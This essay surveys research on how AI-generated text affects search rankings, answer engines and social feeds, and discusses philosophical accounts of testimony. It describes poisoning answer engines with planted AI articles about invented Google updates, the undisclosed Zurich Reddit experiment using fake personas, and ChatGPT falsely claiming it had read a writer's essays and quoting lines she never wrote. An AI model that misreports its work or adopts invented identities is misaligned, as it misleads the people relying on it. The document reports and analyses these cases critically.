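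Companies have begun to use language models as judges to label relevance. Microsoft's Bing has reportedly done so, alongside human experts, since late 2022. If a judge preferred AI text, retrievers trained on its labels could learn the same preference. Balog and colleagues saw no sign of such a preference in the judge they tested.

The language-model judges did favor rankings that other language models had produced. The team built an ideal ranking from human relevance ratings. Human judges scored it 0.892 and the best language-model ranker 0.747. The most capable Gemini judge reversed the order, scoring the ideal ranking 0.864 and the same ranker 0.947. A company that relied on such judges could easily choose the wrong ranking system, whether people or machines wrote the pages being ranked.

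Keyword search favors human text, but less so when a language model rephrases the queries. In their earlier paper, Huang and colleagues tested BM25 and three related methods on eight datasets. With human queries, all 32 combinations of method and dataset favored human text. After GPT-4 rephrased the queries, the preference weakened in every case and reversed in half of them. On one dataset of informal forum answers, BM25's score fell from 0.366 to 0.014, on a scale where 1 is a complete preference for human text.

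Keyword methods rank documents higher when they use the same words as the query, and people tend to choose the same words as other people. A search for "sore belly after hernia op" will match a patient's sentence "my belly was sore" better than a page about abdominal discomfort. The paper found that AI rewrites replace casual words with formal ones, such as "mostly" with "typically", and use fewer emotional words like "humiliated". Answer engines write their own search queries, so a patient's plain language may help less there than in ordinary search.

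### What the rewrite test leaves out

A language model's rewrite of the patient's post keeps the original content, including the walk to the mailbox, so the test measures only the effect of style. In practice, a patient's diary usually competes with a generic guide that lacks such details. A retriever with a mild preference for AI style might still rank the diary first for a question about the fourth day, because only the diary answers it.

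The test also makes small biases look important. The two versions have almost the same meaning, so their scores are nearly tied, and a slight effect of style can decide which ranks higher. Pages on the real web seldom score so closely unless one is a rewrite of the other.

The results are discouraging for that last case, because a publisher who copies a patient's post and has a model rephrase it produces exactly the pair that these studies test. The bias was also larger for some informal writing. Across the five relevance-trained retrievers, AI versions of posts about personal finance averaged 59% of the weighted places, compared with 53% for AI versions of MS MARCO web passages. But the bias was larger still for a biomedical collection about COVID-19, so informal style can't be the whole explanation.

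Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) provide the closest evidence on content in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a document's embedding, without a query, whether annotators would have marked it as relevant. Three current retrievers had more trouble finding documents that the classifiers rated unlikely to be marked relevant, even when those documents were relevant. The effect was weaker and less consistent for BM25.

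According to Valentini and colleagues, the favored documents are mostly complete, self-contained summaries of mainstream subjects, while annotators often leave niche, fragmentary or very technical material unjudged. A fragment like "Today I walked to the mailbox pain-free!" makes little sense to anyone who hasn't read the patient's earlier posts. A week-by-week recovery guide is close to the favored kind of document, whether a nurse or a language model wrote it. The study suggests that content can put testimony at a disadvantage even after a developer has corrected for style, though it doesn't compare AI with human text or isolate first-hand accounts.

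None of these experiments tested the models that rank results in Google Search. Google's RankEmbed, which was trained partly on raters' scores, could have a similar bias toward machine-written text, but links, clicks and site quality also affect the final ranking.

### Adding AI pages to real search results

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), researchers at the search company Naver, tested pools of web pages rather than rewrites of single texts. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and collected ten pages for each from Google's results. They then added AI pages to each pool one at a time, until it held 20 alongside the ten originals. BM25 and a small language model, GPT-5-nano, each ranked the pool, and GPT-5-nano wrote an answer from the top ten.

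| AI pages added | AI share of pool | AI share of top ten (BM25) | AI share of top ten (GPT-5-nano) | Correct answers (BM25) | Correct answers (GPT-5-nano) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 33% | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 10 | 50% | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 20 | 67% | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

In the second row, AI pages could fill at most half of the top ten because there were only five of them, and on average more than four got in. By the end, AI pages received 82% to 87% of the citations in the answers. The share of correct answers hardly changed, but that doesn't measure what else readers may have lost when the original pages disappeared.

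The AI pages had a large advantage because of how the team made them. For each one, GPT-5-nano merged a random selection of the ten originals into one article. The team told it to act as a search optimization specialist and to include distinctive keywords from those originals. The resulting page could combine the best parts of several pages that Google had already ranked highly. By the team's automated check, 66.8% of the AI pages gave the correct answer, compared with 51.7% of the originals.

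Accuracy alone would have raised the AI share somewhat. If the rankers had picked correct pages at random, AI pages would have filled about 56% of the top ten when they made up half the pool, and about 72% when they made up two-thirds. The actual shares were higher, probably because of the keywords and wider coverage. But the team didn't ask human writers to merge the same pages with the same keywords, so it is unknown whether AI authorship itself made any difference.

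Another part of the experiment suggests that AI authorship itself made little difference to the rankings. The team had GPT-5-nano write pages without the originals and replace correct facts with plausible errors. When these pages made up two-thirds of the pool, they filled 19% of the top ten results ranked by BM25 and less than 0.1% of those ranked by GPT-5-nano. The same model had written both kinds of AI page, so the rankings depended mainly on the pages' content.

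This is still bad for people who write from experience. Under these conditions, a page that combines ten patients' diaries could outrank all ten, at almost no cost to the publisher. Yu and colleagues describe answer accuracy in such a system as deceptively healthy, because the usual tests would not detect a problem. On the live web, a new page would also need links and a reputation, which this experiment left out.

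### Answer engines that cite AI text

Once people publish a model's answers, the model may retrieve them for the next person who asks. Druck and Smith (2026), two researchers at Graphite, simulated this loop in *RAG Collapse*. They started with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for questions such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" A language model answered each question ten times from those pages. They then had the model expand one or more of the answers into online articles, added these to the sources, and repeated the process.

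Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended with uniform answers. For questions about products, people or places, answers counted as uniform if all ten named exactly the same ones. For other questions, the sampled answers all had to be paraphrases of one another. A few questions had uniform answers from the start, but in the largest group, 742 questions where the new articles had to compete for retrieval, the share with uniform answers rose from 7% to 74%.

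The model cited articles based on its own answers 38.9% of the time, other AI pages 9.4% of the time, and human pages 7.4% of the time. Part of the gap arises because an article that expands an answer to a question addresses that question directly. After Druck and Smith controlled for eight measures of quality, the citation rate was still 26 percentage points higher for articles based on the model's own answers, with no increase for other AI pages.

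The study is evidence that models favor their own answers, and against a general preference for AI text. A publisher who asks a model which washing machine lasts longest and posts the reply might have an edge over a reviewer who tested five machines, at least when the same model is given both pages. The study couldn't determine whether the model responds to the style of its own answer or to conclusions it would have reached anyway.

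The simulations also assume that people publish nothing new while the AI articles accumulate. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* notes that the simulations don't prove that real AI search is collapsing. Many reviewers testing new washing machines could keep the answers varied if the retriever found their pages.

Real answer engines cite a good deal of AI text. A detector classified 38.9% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for these questions in January 2026 as AI or mixed text, and 42.7% in June. Graphite earlier found 18% for ChatGPT and Perplexity, but it counted only articles that were mostly AI text and covered a wider range of questions. The new questions are mostly requests to compare products, companies or places, which marketers often target. For more general questions, the June share was 27.5%.

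Authorship labels might change which sources these engines cite. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* tested three language models that were told either the name of each source's author or that an AI had written it. The models may favor sources labeled with a human author. That would help real patients only if accounts from invented patients couldn't carry the same label.

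False claims in AI text can seem true once answer engines cite them. In September 2025, Ray, the search consultant, asked the answer engine Perplexity for recent news, and it described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" from Google that did not exist. Perplexity had cited two blog posts by marketing agencies, both of which Ray concluded were AI-generated, according to PPC Land. Other sites then repeated the story, which gave answer engines more pages to cite.

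In January 2026, Ray tested the same weakness by posting an AI-written article about another invented update, which Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, AI Overviews repeated the claim, including the pizza detail, although Ray's blog was the only source. ChatGPT also repeated the claim, but with a warning that it didn't match Google's official announcements.

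Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, got a similar result with a made-up article that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Google replied that very few people would ever search for this and that answers can be worse when little information exists. This weakness applies to human-written text as well as AI text. If an answer engine finds only one page on a topic, it has nothing to compare that page with, and there may be only one page about recovering from a rare operation.

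## What engagement-ranked feeds do with AI text and invented personal stories

Engagement affects ranking more in social media feeds than in search, so if engagement ranking pushes out first-hand accounts, the effect should be easiest to find in feeds.

### What engagement ranking selects

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter a few months before it became X. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

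Readers judged the ranked tweets angrier than the recent ones by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the recent ones. For political tweets, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. Ranked tweets also expressed more hostility toward political opponents. The recent tweets came from accounts people had chosen to follow, so the difference is what the ranking added.

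The team also asked people, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Ranked tweets scored 0.06 standard deviations higher than recent ones overall, but ranked political tweets scored 0.18 lower than recent political ones. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked timeline, so for politics, the ranking held people's attention with tweets they valued less.

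Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by these stated wishes. The result was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because tweets from the other political side dropped out. This is a weak test of what a real feed could do, because a real feed has far more tweets to choose from.

For a patient's post about walking to the mailbox, the small overall result probably matters more than the political one, because it suggests that readers often want to see the posts they engage with. But the ranking also favors emotional posts, and a language model can easily add fear or relief to an invented recovery. Asking readers what they want wouldn't remove that advantage, since someone moved by an invented recovery may well ask for more. The audit took place less than three months after ChatGPT's release and did not examine who or what had written the tweets.

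### Whether AI text earns more engagement

The most recent evidence comes from LinkedIn. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) ran a detector called EditLens on 995,629 public posts of at least 50 words, published between June 2025 and February 2026. EditLens scores each text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI-generated). A post that scored 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts received 1.5% more reactions and comments.

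That advantage is small. A quarter of the posts scored below 0.414 and a quarter scored above 0.594. A score of 0.594 rather than 0.414 is associated with about 3% more engagement, or two extra reactions or comments on a post with the median engagement of 76.

AI-assisted posts are longer and less likely to contain links, and both traits are associated with more engagement. Length accounts for about 60% of the association between AI assistance and engagement, and links account for another 34%. When Wu and colleagues held ten such features constant, the advantage in total engagement almost disappeared. A person who wrote longer posts without links might do just as well without AI. Posts with a link received 17% less engagement than the same author's other posts, which is discouraging for a reviewer who wants to link to her test data.

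Across all posts, without any controls, a post with a 0.1 higher AI score had 3% fewer reactions but 10% more comments. Software may have written some of those comments. The study doesn't identify what wrote them, and LinkedIn says it blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day (Fortune, 2026).

Wu and colleagues also compared the first and second halves of each author's posting history. When an author's average AI score rose by at least 0.1, engagement per post rose by 5.6% and the author posted 10.7% more often, so total engagement rose by about 17%. When the score fell by at least 0.1, engagement per post dropped by 6.4%. AI use may not explain these changes, because a consultant who has just opened a business, for example, might start using AI and work harder to attract readers at the same time. EditLens placed 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT in its highest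 class, compared with 23% of recent ones, so it partly measures a style that people already used.

*@GrokSet* (2026), a study of conversations on X involving the chatbot Grok, found that Grok's posts got about 8.3% fewer likes than human posts in the same conversation. Because Grok posts under its own name, the comparison needs no AI-text detector, but it is also a poor guide to AI text that passes for a person's. Wu and colleagues cite TikTok research in which labels disclosing AI content reduced engagement.

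La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran the detector Fast-DetectGPT on nine million long Reddit comments from 51 communities, written between 2022 and 2024. They counted a comment as AI text only if the detector gave it a probability of at least 99%. Then they compared the votes for AI and human comments in the same community and month, wherever they had at least 50 of each. About three-quarters of the 102 comparisons showed no consistent difference. In nearly all the rest, AI comments scored higher. (The paper's text counts 26 such cases, while its table adds up to 24.)

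Ten of these cases came from a relationship-advice community. In those months, a randomly chosen AI comment beat a randomly chosen human comment about 28 percentage points more often than it lost.

La Cava and colleagues also used classifiers to identify what the comments offered readers. In all five kinds of community they studied, human comments contained more parallels with people's own traits and experiences than AI comments did. In communities for information and support, AI comments offered more warmth and reassurance. Readers may therefore reward reassurance from a writer with no experience of the problem, which would put first-hand accounts at a disadvantage. But AI comments in support communities were also longer, averaging 339 words compared with 265 for human ones, and the study did not match comments by topic or by their authors' popularity.

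An older study, *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite pattern on Medium, a blogging site, where the share of AI text rose from about 2% to 37%. The researchers trained a detector called OSM-Det and ran it on 1.2 million Medium posts, 245,000 Quora answers and 982,000 Reddit comments. The samples ran from January 2022 to October 2024, or to July 2024 for Reddit. On Quora, the share of AI text peaked at 39% in August 2023 and fell to about 20% by autumn 2024. On Reddit, it stayed below 3%.

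The team measured engagement only on Medium, in a sample of 16,600 posts with equal numbers of AI and human texts. AI posts averaged 69 likes, compared with 128 for human posts. The gap persisted among authors with few followers and those with many.

The LinkedIn and Medium results can both be right. Sun and colleagues compared different authors, while Wu and colleagues' main result compares posts by the same author. A weak writer who starts using AI may get more likes than before but still fewer than a good writer who doesn't use it. Medium also limits how widely it recommends AI-written posts, and that policy could explain part of the gap there. The figures from LinkedIn, Reddit and Medium are totals, not rates per view, so a post may have few likes because readers found it boring or because few people saw it.

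### What people see in their feeds

404 Media reported that Pangram, which makes AI detectors, analyzed roughly a million posts that users of its browser extension had scrolled through on LinkedIn, Medium, X, Reddit and Substack. AI text made up a quarter of the posts over 250 words, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. The share was 41% on LinkedIn and about 10% on Substack, while people had written 98% of the replies on Reddit. LinkedIn supplied a third of the posts scanned but 62% of the AI text, according to PPC Land.

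These figures measure exposure, which most studies of social media don't. But people who install an AI detector may have unusual feeds, and the data don't include posts each feed could have shown but didn't. The figures therefore can't show whether ranking raised or lowered the share of AI text. Detectors also give different results. Originality AI, another detection company, had earlier put the share among longer English posts on LinkedIn at 54%, according to The Hustle's *That obnoxious LinkedInfluencer might be a bot*.

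LinkedIn's "collaborative articles" began with text from a language model and invited members to add what they had learned at work. Contributors could earn a badge for their profiles. A spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that members wanted other people's "been there, done that" experience, but some users complained that the badge encouraged people to add more AI text instead.

In July 2026, LinkedIn introduced a button that lets readers flag a post because it "seems like AI slop", meaning low-quality AI content. More than a million people had used it by late August, according to Fortune (2026). LinkedIn said the button was working (Bell, 2026, *LinkedIn says its AI slop button is working*). TechRadar's *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button* asked why the feed was still full of AI slop. The button can catch only posts that sound like AI. Few readers would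 flag a convincing invented story, but many might flag a real patient's post if she had let a model tidy her prose.

### How reach becomes income

Most LinkedIn members gain customers or job offers from a popular post, but some platforms pay creators directly. X began sharing revenue with creators in 2023 and later tied payments to engagement from its paying subscribers. Facebook's content monetization program, which Meta began testing in 2024, pays admitted creators according to how well their videos, photos and text posts perform. These payments let people earn money from a story without running a website or selling anything.

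If a platform pays ten cents per thousand views (a made-up rate), an invented story that costs two cents earns that back after 200 views. Attention is also spread unevenly, which favors people who post a lot. In Wu and colleagues' LinkedIn data, the median post got 76 reactions and comments but the mean was 373, because a few posts did extremely well. A patient has one recovery to describe, while someone who can invent 100 stories for two dollars has 100 chances at a hit.

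Platforms can also refuse to pay for AI text. Since May 2024, Medium has barred AI-generated writing from the program that pays its writers. The rule only affects text that Medium recognizes as AI-generated, so someone who disguises it well can still be paid.

### Google Discover

Google Discover shows people a personalized feed of articles, mainly on phones, without them having to search. Google doesn't need to pay publishers for popular stories there, because they earn money from ads on their own pages. In November 2025, the trade publication Press Gazette published examples of fake AI-generated stories that had appeared in the feed. Google replied that it kept "the vast majority of spam" out of Discover and was working on a fix for this type of spam, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Working On Fixing Google Discover AI Spam Problem* (2025).

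The following month, Andy Almeida of Google's trust and safety team gave a talk in Zurich that included a slide describing Discover as having "minimal alignment" with Search ranking. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2025), the reporter recalls Almeida explaining that Google wanted Discover to promote small publishers that might not rank well in Search, so it couldn't rely on signals that favor the most authoritative sites. The reporter suspected that this was partly why Discover had such a spam problem. A feed that promotes unknown sites will help spammers as well as patients with new blogs.

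On February 5, 2026, Google released an update meant to show more local articles, less clickbait, and more original work from sites with expertise in a subject (Google, 2026). Google would assess expertise topic by topic, so a local newspaper with a gardening section could qualify on gardening, but a film site with a single gardening article probably wouldn't. This helps small specialist publishers more than witnesses, who often write only once. The announcement did not mention AI text.

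By December 4, 2026, Google Discover had begun using Search's signals for detecting AI slop and had an eligibility check for policy violations and low-quality material (Southern, 2026, *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover*). According to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Discover Combats AI Slop With Search Signals*, Google stated in its slides that user reports and negative interactions "decreased substantially" afterward. Schwartz suggested that many Discover articles are too new for Google to use all its Search signals, though the slop signals may still work.

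The slides Schwartz describes give no figures for the decrease in complaints. The decrease is good evidence that Google removed some obvious junk, but not that it caught invented stories that readers believe. Google hasn't shown whether small publishers lost visibility when Discover adopted the new signals.

Google is also preparing to put its own AI text in the feed. *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover* (Southern, 2026) describes job listings for teams that would generate and recommend such content. *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* (Southern, 2026) describes an internal roadmap for a feed that could tell people about events even when nobody has written about them. Job listings and roadmaps don't establish what Google will release, but even accurate, clearly labeled AI summaries would take up places that articles by other people could have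 filled.

### Invented victims on Facebook

In 2025, the Auschwitz Memorial warned that Facebook pages were publishing AI-generated pictures of supposed Holocaust victims, often with invented stories. The news agency AFP described one post that showed a curly-haired girl on a tricycle and named her as Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who had died in Auschwitz. There is no evidence that she existed. Such posts are biographies rather than first-person accounts, but readers value both because they believe that someone lived through the events.

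A BBC investigation in August 2025 traced many of the images to a network of creators in Pakistan who exchanged advice on making money from Facebook. Some images got tens of thousands of likes and shares. The creators used Meta's monetization program, so they could earn money from the attention of people who believed the stories.

No editor reviewed these pages' posts before readers saw them. Facebook's ranking probably helped spread the posts, although the BBC didn't test this with an experiment. Earlier research by DiResta and Goldstein had found that Facebook's feed showed people AI-generated images from spam pages they didn't follow.

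In January 2026, German memorials and archives published an open letter asking platforms to act against invented Holocaust content without waiting for users to report it, to label it, and to stop its creators from earning money from it. The institutions also warned that fakes could lead people to distrust authentic documents. A family's real photograph might then lose its value as evidence even if the feed still displayed it.

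### The Margaux Blanchard essays

Editors can also let invented experience through. In 2025, Business Insider published personal essays under the name Margaux Blanchard, including one about having a first child at 45. Wired published an article under the same name about couples who married in the video game Minecraft. That August, Press Gazette reported that at least six publications had removed Blanchard's work. Jacob Furedi, the editor of Dispatch magazine, had become suspicious when Blanchard pitched a story about a Colorado town that did not seem to exist.

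Wired concluded that its article was AI-generated and admitted that it had not properly fact-checked the piece. Two detectors had rated the text as probably human. Business Insider later removed around 40 essays with suspect bylines, according to the Washington Post.

Here the editors were misled first, and readers saw the stories because the editors published them. Ranking systems could then have spread the stories further, because an essay in an established magazine benefits from the reputation of the magazine's site. But editors can also telephone a source or ask a writer for proof, which a ranking system normally doesn't do.

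### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. In some comments, the supposed writer was an invented person, such as a male victim of statutory rape, a trauma counselor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

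The community's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Users had believed they were arguing with people, and the moderators had rules against undisclosed AI comments. The researchers' draft reported that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human comments, judging by the marks users award when an argument persuades them. After protests, the researchers decided not to publish.

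The experiment shows that AI comments with false identities could go unnoticed for months in a community of attentive readers. It is weaker evidence that the invented personal stories made the comments persuasive. The researchers varied whether the model received personal details about the reader, but they did not vary whether it invented a story about the writer. Many comments contained no such story, and the model may have been persuasive because it argued better than the average commenter.

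Ranking played only a minor part in this deception, because anyone can reply on Reddit and the person who started a discussion will usually read the replies whether or not other users upvote them. Votes could still have made the AI comments more visible to everyone else.

### AI-written product reviews

Ranking systems often determine which product reviews shoppers see first. In 2025, Pangram examined about 30,000 reviews from the front pages of 500 best-selling products on Amazon and classified around 3% as AI-generated. About 74% of the AI-generated reviews gave five stars, compared with 59% of the human ones. Most of the AI-generated reviews carried Amazon's "verified purchase" label.

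Pangram's figures show that AI text reached prominent places, but not how many of the reviews were false. Someone who had used a washing machine for two years might have asked a model to write up her notes, while a seller might have paid someone to buy the machine and praise it. Both reviews could carry the same label and get the same score from a detector. The high ratings could come from paid praise or from satisfied customers who wanted to save time.

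Shoppers are unlikely to be able to tell real reviews from AI-written ones by reading them. In a 2024 study, Balázs Kovács of Yale asked people to distinguish real Yelp restaurant reviews from versions written by OpenAI's GPT-4. They did about as well as they would have by guessing.

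## What is lost when accurate text replaces a witness

If an invented review of a washing machine happens to be accurate and readers can't tell it from a real one, it isn't obvious that they have lost anything. Google holds that pages should be judged by their usefulness, regardless of how they were made. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, answers stayed about as accurate when AI pages pushed out the originals. People who think AI text drives out testimony need to explain what an error-free page is missing. Philosophers asked much the same question about human speakers long before language models existed.

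### Learning from what someone tells you

David Hume thought no kind of reasoning was more common or more useful than relying on other people's testimony and "the reports of eye-witnesses" (Gelfert, 2018, *Testimony*). Philosophers disagree about how testimony works. On the transmission view, it is like memory. Just as you can't remember what you never knew, you can't come to know something from a speaker who doesn't know it. A patient who had swelling on day seven can pass on knowledge that a publisher who invents a patient doesn't have.

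The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a counterexample from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Stella, a creationist, teaches biology to fourth graders. She has read the textbooks and tells the class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but she doesn't believe it. Her pupils still seem to learn it from her. If so, a speaker can give others knowledge that she lacks, and perhaps a language model with no beliefs can too.

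Stella's lesson is reliable because it comes from textbooks, which draw on people who studied the fossils. An AI summary of real recovery diaries resembles her lesson. An invented diary is closer to a case by Sanford Goldberg, in which Wilma's normally honest friend Fred makes up a story that Barney has been at a conference all day. The story happens to be true and Wilma believes it, but Goldberg argues that she doesn't know it, because Fred would have told her the same thing if Barney had stayed at home.

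A model does better than Fred on typical facts because it learned from many real accounts, so a diary it invents will probably put the swelling in the right week. But people read diaries partly for what wasn't typical, such as a numb patch that nobody had warned the patient about. If a model adds a numb patch to make the story convincing, that detail can be right only in the way Fred was.

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that even a highly accurate model can't give knowledge to people who trust it. Pritchard compares it to a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump. The parachute is statistically reliable, but nobody should trust it, because it could easily have stayed shut. This argument seems too sweeping to apply to every AI answer. If hundreds of medical pages agree on when patients can drive after a hernia repair, a model given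 those pages may not come close to getting the answer wrong. The argument is stronger for rare operations, where the model has little information to draw on.

### Whether a model can testify

Under C. A. J. Coady's influential definition, a speaker testifies when she offers a statement as evidence, has the competence, authority or credentials to make it truly, and addresses people who need evidence on an open question. A patient has an authority about her third night after surgery that even her surgeon lacks, because she lived through it. A model lacks that authority too, because it has no such experience to report.

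Critics think Coady's conditions are too strict, since even a hopelessly unreliable speaker testifies. Lackey therefore defines testimony separately for speakers and hearers. A speaker testifies by intending to convey information, but a hearer can receive testimony by reasonably taking someone's words to convey it. By that standard, the reader of a convincing invented diary receives testimony even though no one testified as a speaker.

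In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran distinguishes believing a person from believing a statement. Someone who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, and Moran thinks this gives you a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does. Lackey objects that an eavesdropper who hears the same words, and knows the speaker equally well, has just as good a reason to believe them, although the speaker promised the eavesdropper nothing. Most people who find an old forum thread through a search are in the eavesdropper's position.

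But a responsible author also has practical value. The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that two identical texts can deserve different treatment, because readers can question a human author and remember how reliable that person has been. A patient who wrote about swelling can add that she'd had open surgery, which might matter a lot to someone about to have keyhole surgery. On many old threads the author has left, so readers lose less there than the essay implies.

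Chatbots answer questions too. Williams and Bayne (2024) point out in *Chatting with Bots* that chatbots defend and explain their statements, and withdraw them when challenged. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that making an assertion also requires being open to sanctions. They imagine a thermometer that has a button for reporting bad readings and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism, but losing credibility isn't bad for it, and they think the same is true of current chatbots. Williams and Bayne take this objection seriously and put chatbots in a middle category, "proto-assertion", partly by comparison with how children learn to assert things. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and argue that chatbots have minds and perform full speech acts, according to the program of UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026).

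An invented diary would be false testimony even if Cappelen and Dever are right. Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that a chatbot's sentences can be true or false whether or not it has a mind. They discuss a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to assess her essays. It told her that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she hadn't written. ChatGPT hadn't read the essays, and a better theory of assertion wouldn't change that.

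A diary about a hernia repair can get the medical facts right and still be false about its author. If it says "I walked to the mailbox on day four" and there was no walk, a check on the medical facts would miss the falsehood. Šekrst (2026) notes in *Who Put the I in AI?* that models asked to write a diary from their own point of view often describe a human lifestyle. For such text to count as evidence of what it describes, Šekrst requires both reference and causation, which roughly means that the words have to be about a real thing and that thing has to have helped produce them.

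### Five witnesses, or one witness five times

The strongest argument that something is lost doesn't depend on a theory of assertion. Suppose a patient wants to know whether a new wound dressing causes rashes, and puts the odds at 1 to 10, or about 9%. Then she reads an account by someone who used the dressing and got a rash. If such an account is three times as likely when the dressing causes rashes as when it doesn't, it triples her odds to 3 to 10, or about 23%.

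Each further report triples the odds again if the reports are independent. This means that, once we fix whether the dressing causes rashes, one person's report doesn't make another's any more likely. After $n$ independent reports,

$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{10} \times 3^n$$

Five reports bring the odds that the dressing causes rashes to 243 to 10, or 96%. But if a publisher has a model rewrite one user's account as five pages, the pages add no evidence beyond that account, because once the publisher had the account, it would have made them whether the dressing causes rashes or not.

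| Accounts she reads | Chance that the dressing causes rashes, if each account has a different witness | Chance if all the accounts come from one witness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 47% | 23% |
| 3 | 73% | 23% |
| 5 | 96% | 23% |

Each of the five pages can be accurate about the rash. But a reader who mistakes them for the accounts of five people will be 96% sure of something her evidence makes only 23% likely. If the publisher invented all five accounts without regard to the facts, her estimate should stay at 9%.

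Invented accounts also make real ones less useful. Suppose that 30% of real users mention a rash if the dressing causes rashes and 10% if it doesn't, while invented accounts mention one 20% of the time either way. If half of all accounts are invented and she can't tell which, the chance that an account mentions a rash is 25% if the dressing causes rashes and 15% if it doesn't. After reading five accounts that mention a rash, she can then be only 56% confident that the dressing causes rashes, even if real people wrote all five.

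Philosophers disagree about whether hearers need positive reasons to trust a speaker or may trust anyone they have no reason to doubt. Both sides would probably give the same advice to someone who knows that half the accounts are fake, since that is a reason for doubt.

Human witnesses aren't always independent either. Patients read one another's posts, and someone who has just read about a rash may look harder for one. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* gives the example of Carol and Bob, who separately accuse Alice of dishonesty but both rely on what Eve told them. Anyone judging Alice should check for a shared source by asking Carol and Bob where they heard the claim, but the reader of a rewritten page usually has nobody to ask.

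The mere existence of an account used to be evidence. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) that the fact that an expert wrote a text is itself a sign that its view deserves thought. Similarly, a patient who spends half an hour describing a rash probably found it unpleasant. The existence of an AI-generated page that cost two cents suggests only that someone hoped to profit from it.

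### Things nobody has written about yet

A rewritten account at least began with a witness, but there may be no account of a new side effect or yesterday's flood to rewrite. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, explains that a model trained on text benefits from past checking. If doctors corrected a mistake about hernia repairs years ago, the model may have learned the corrected version. But after training ends, a new fact can affect the model's output only if something supplies it, such as a search tool or a sensor.

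Reynolds illustrates the difference with the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." A laboratory can produce it with a calibrated instrument, and a language model can produce it because numbers like this are common in lab reports. The sentence means the same in both cases and may be true in both. But if the amount of lead changed, only the laboratory's sentence would change.

An answer engine can report yesterday's flood if a resident posted about it or a river gauge recorded it. The gauge measures the water's height better than a witness could, but it can't detect that the footbridge is loose. A model might predict a side effect from a drug's chemistry, but somebody has to take the drug before anyone can know whether the prediction is right. So although answer engines can spread a first report much faster than a forum could, they still need someone to make it.

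### More alike, more cheerful and no less accurate

To measure some of what changes as AI text spreads, Dolezal and colleagues checked facts and compared the meaning and tone of the new websites in their sample. They converted each page into an embedding and calculated how similar each pair was, on a scale where unrelated pages score about 0 and identical ones score 1. Pairs of AI pages averaged 0.0701 and pairs of human pages 0.0526, so average similarity was 33% higher among the AI pages.

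Both numbers are low because two random websites have little in common. The effect on the whole web may also be small so far. If 35% of new pages are AI text, about 12% of randomly chosen pairs consist of two AI pages. If an AI page and a human page are no more alike than two human pages, the average similarity of all pairs would rise by about 4%.

The difference in tone was larger. A sentiment classifier gave AI pages an average positive score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for human pages. If recovery stories shifted in the same direction, readers would find fewer accounts of a bad third night and might take their own as a sign that something had gone wrong. But the study didn't examine recovery stories, and part of the gap may exist because AI text is more common on commercial sites, which are likely to sound positive whoever writes them.

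Dolezal and colleagues also found that, across their 33 monthly samples, pages were more alike (a correlation of 0.47) and more positive (0.56) in months with more AI text. The amount of AI text was not significantly correlated with factual errors (−0.19) or similarity of writing style (0.24), although 83% of the Americans surveyed for the study agreed that individual writing styles were disappearing.

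The correlation shows that two monthly averages rose and fell together, but it can't show that one caused the other. The share of AI text rose for most of the period, so anything else that grew steadily between 2022 and 2025 would correlate with it too. If the Internet Archive had gradually saved more shops' websites, for example, the average page would have become more cheerful even without AI. A better test would be whether the tone changed most in the months when the share of AI text jumped.

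The result for accuracy is even weaker. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* estimates that the fact-checkers covered only about 250 websites, or seven or eight a month. With up to five claims from each site, one extra false claim would raise a month's error rate by two or three percentage points, so noise could easily hide a moderate effect.

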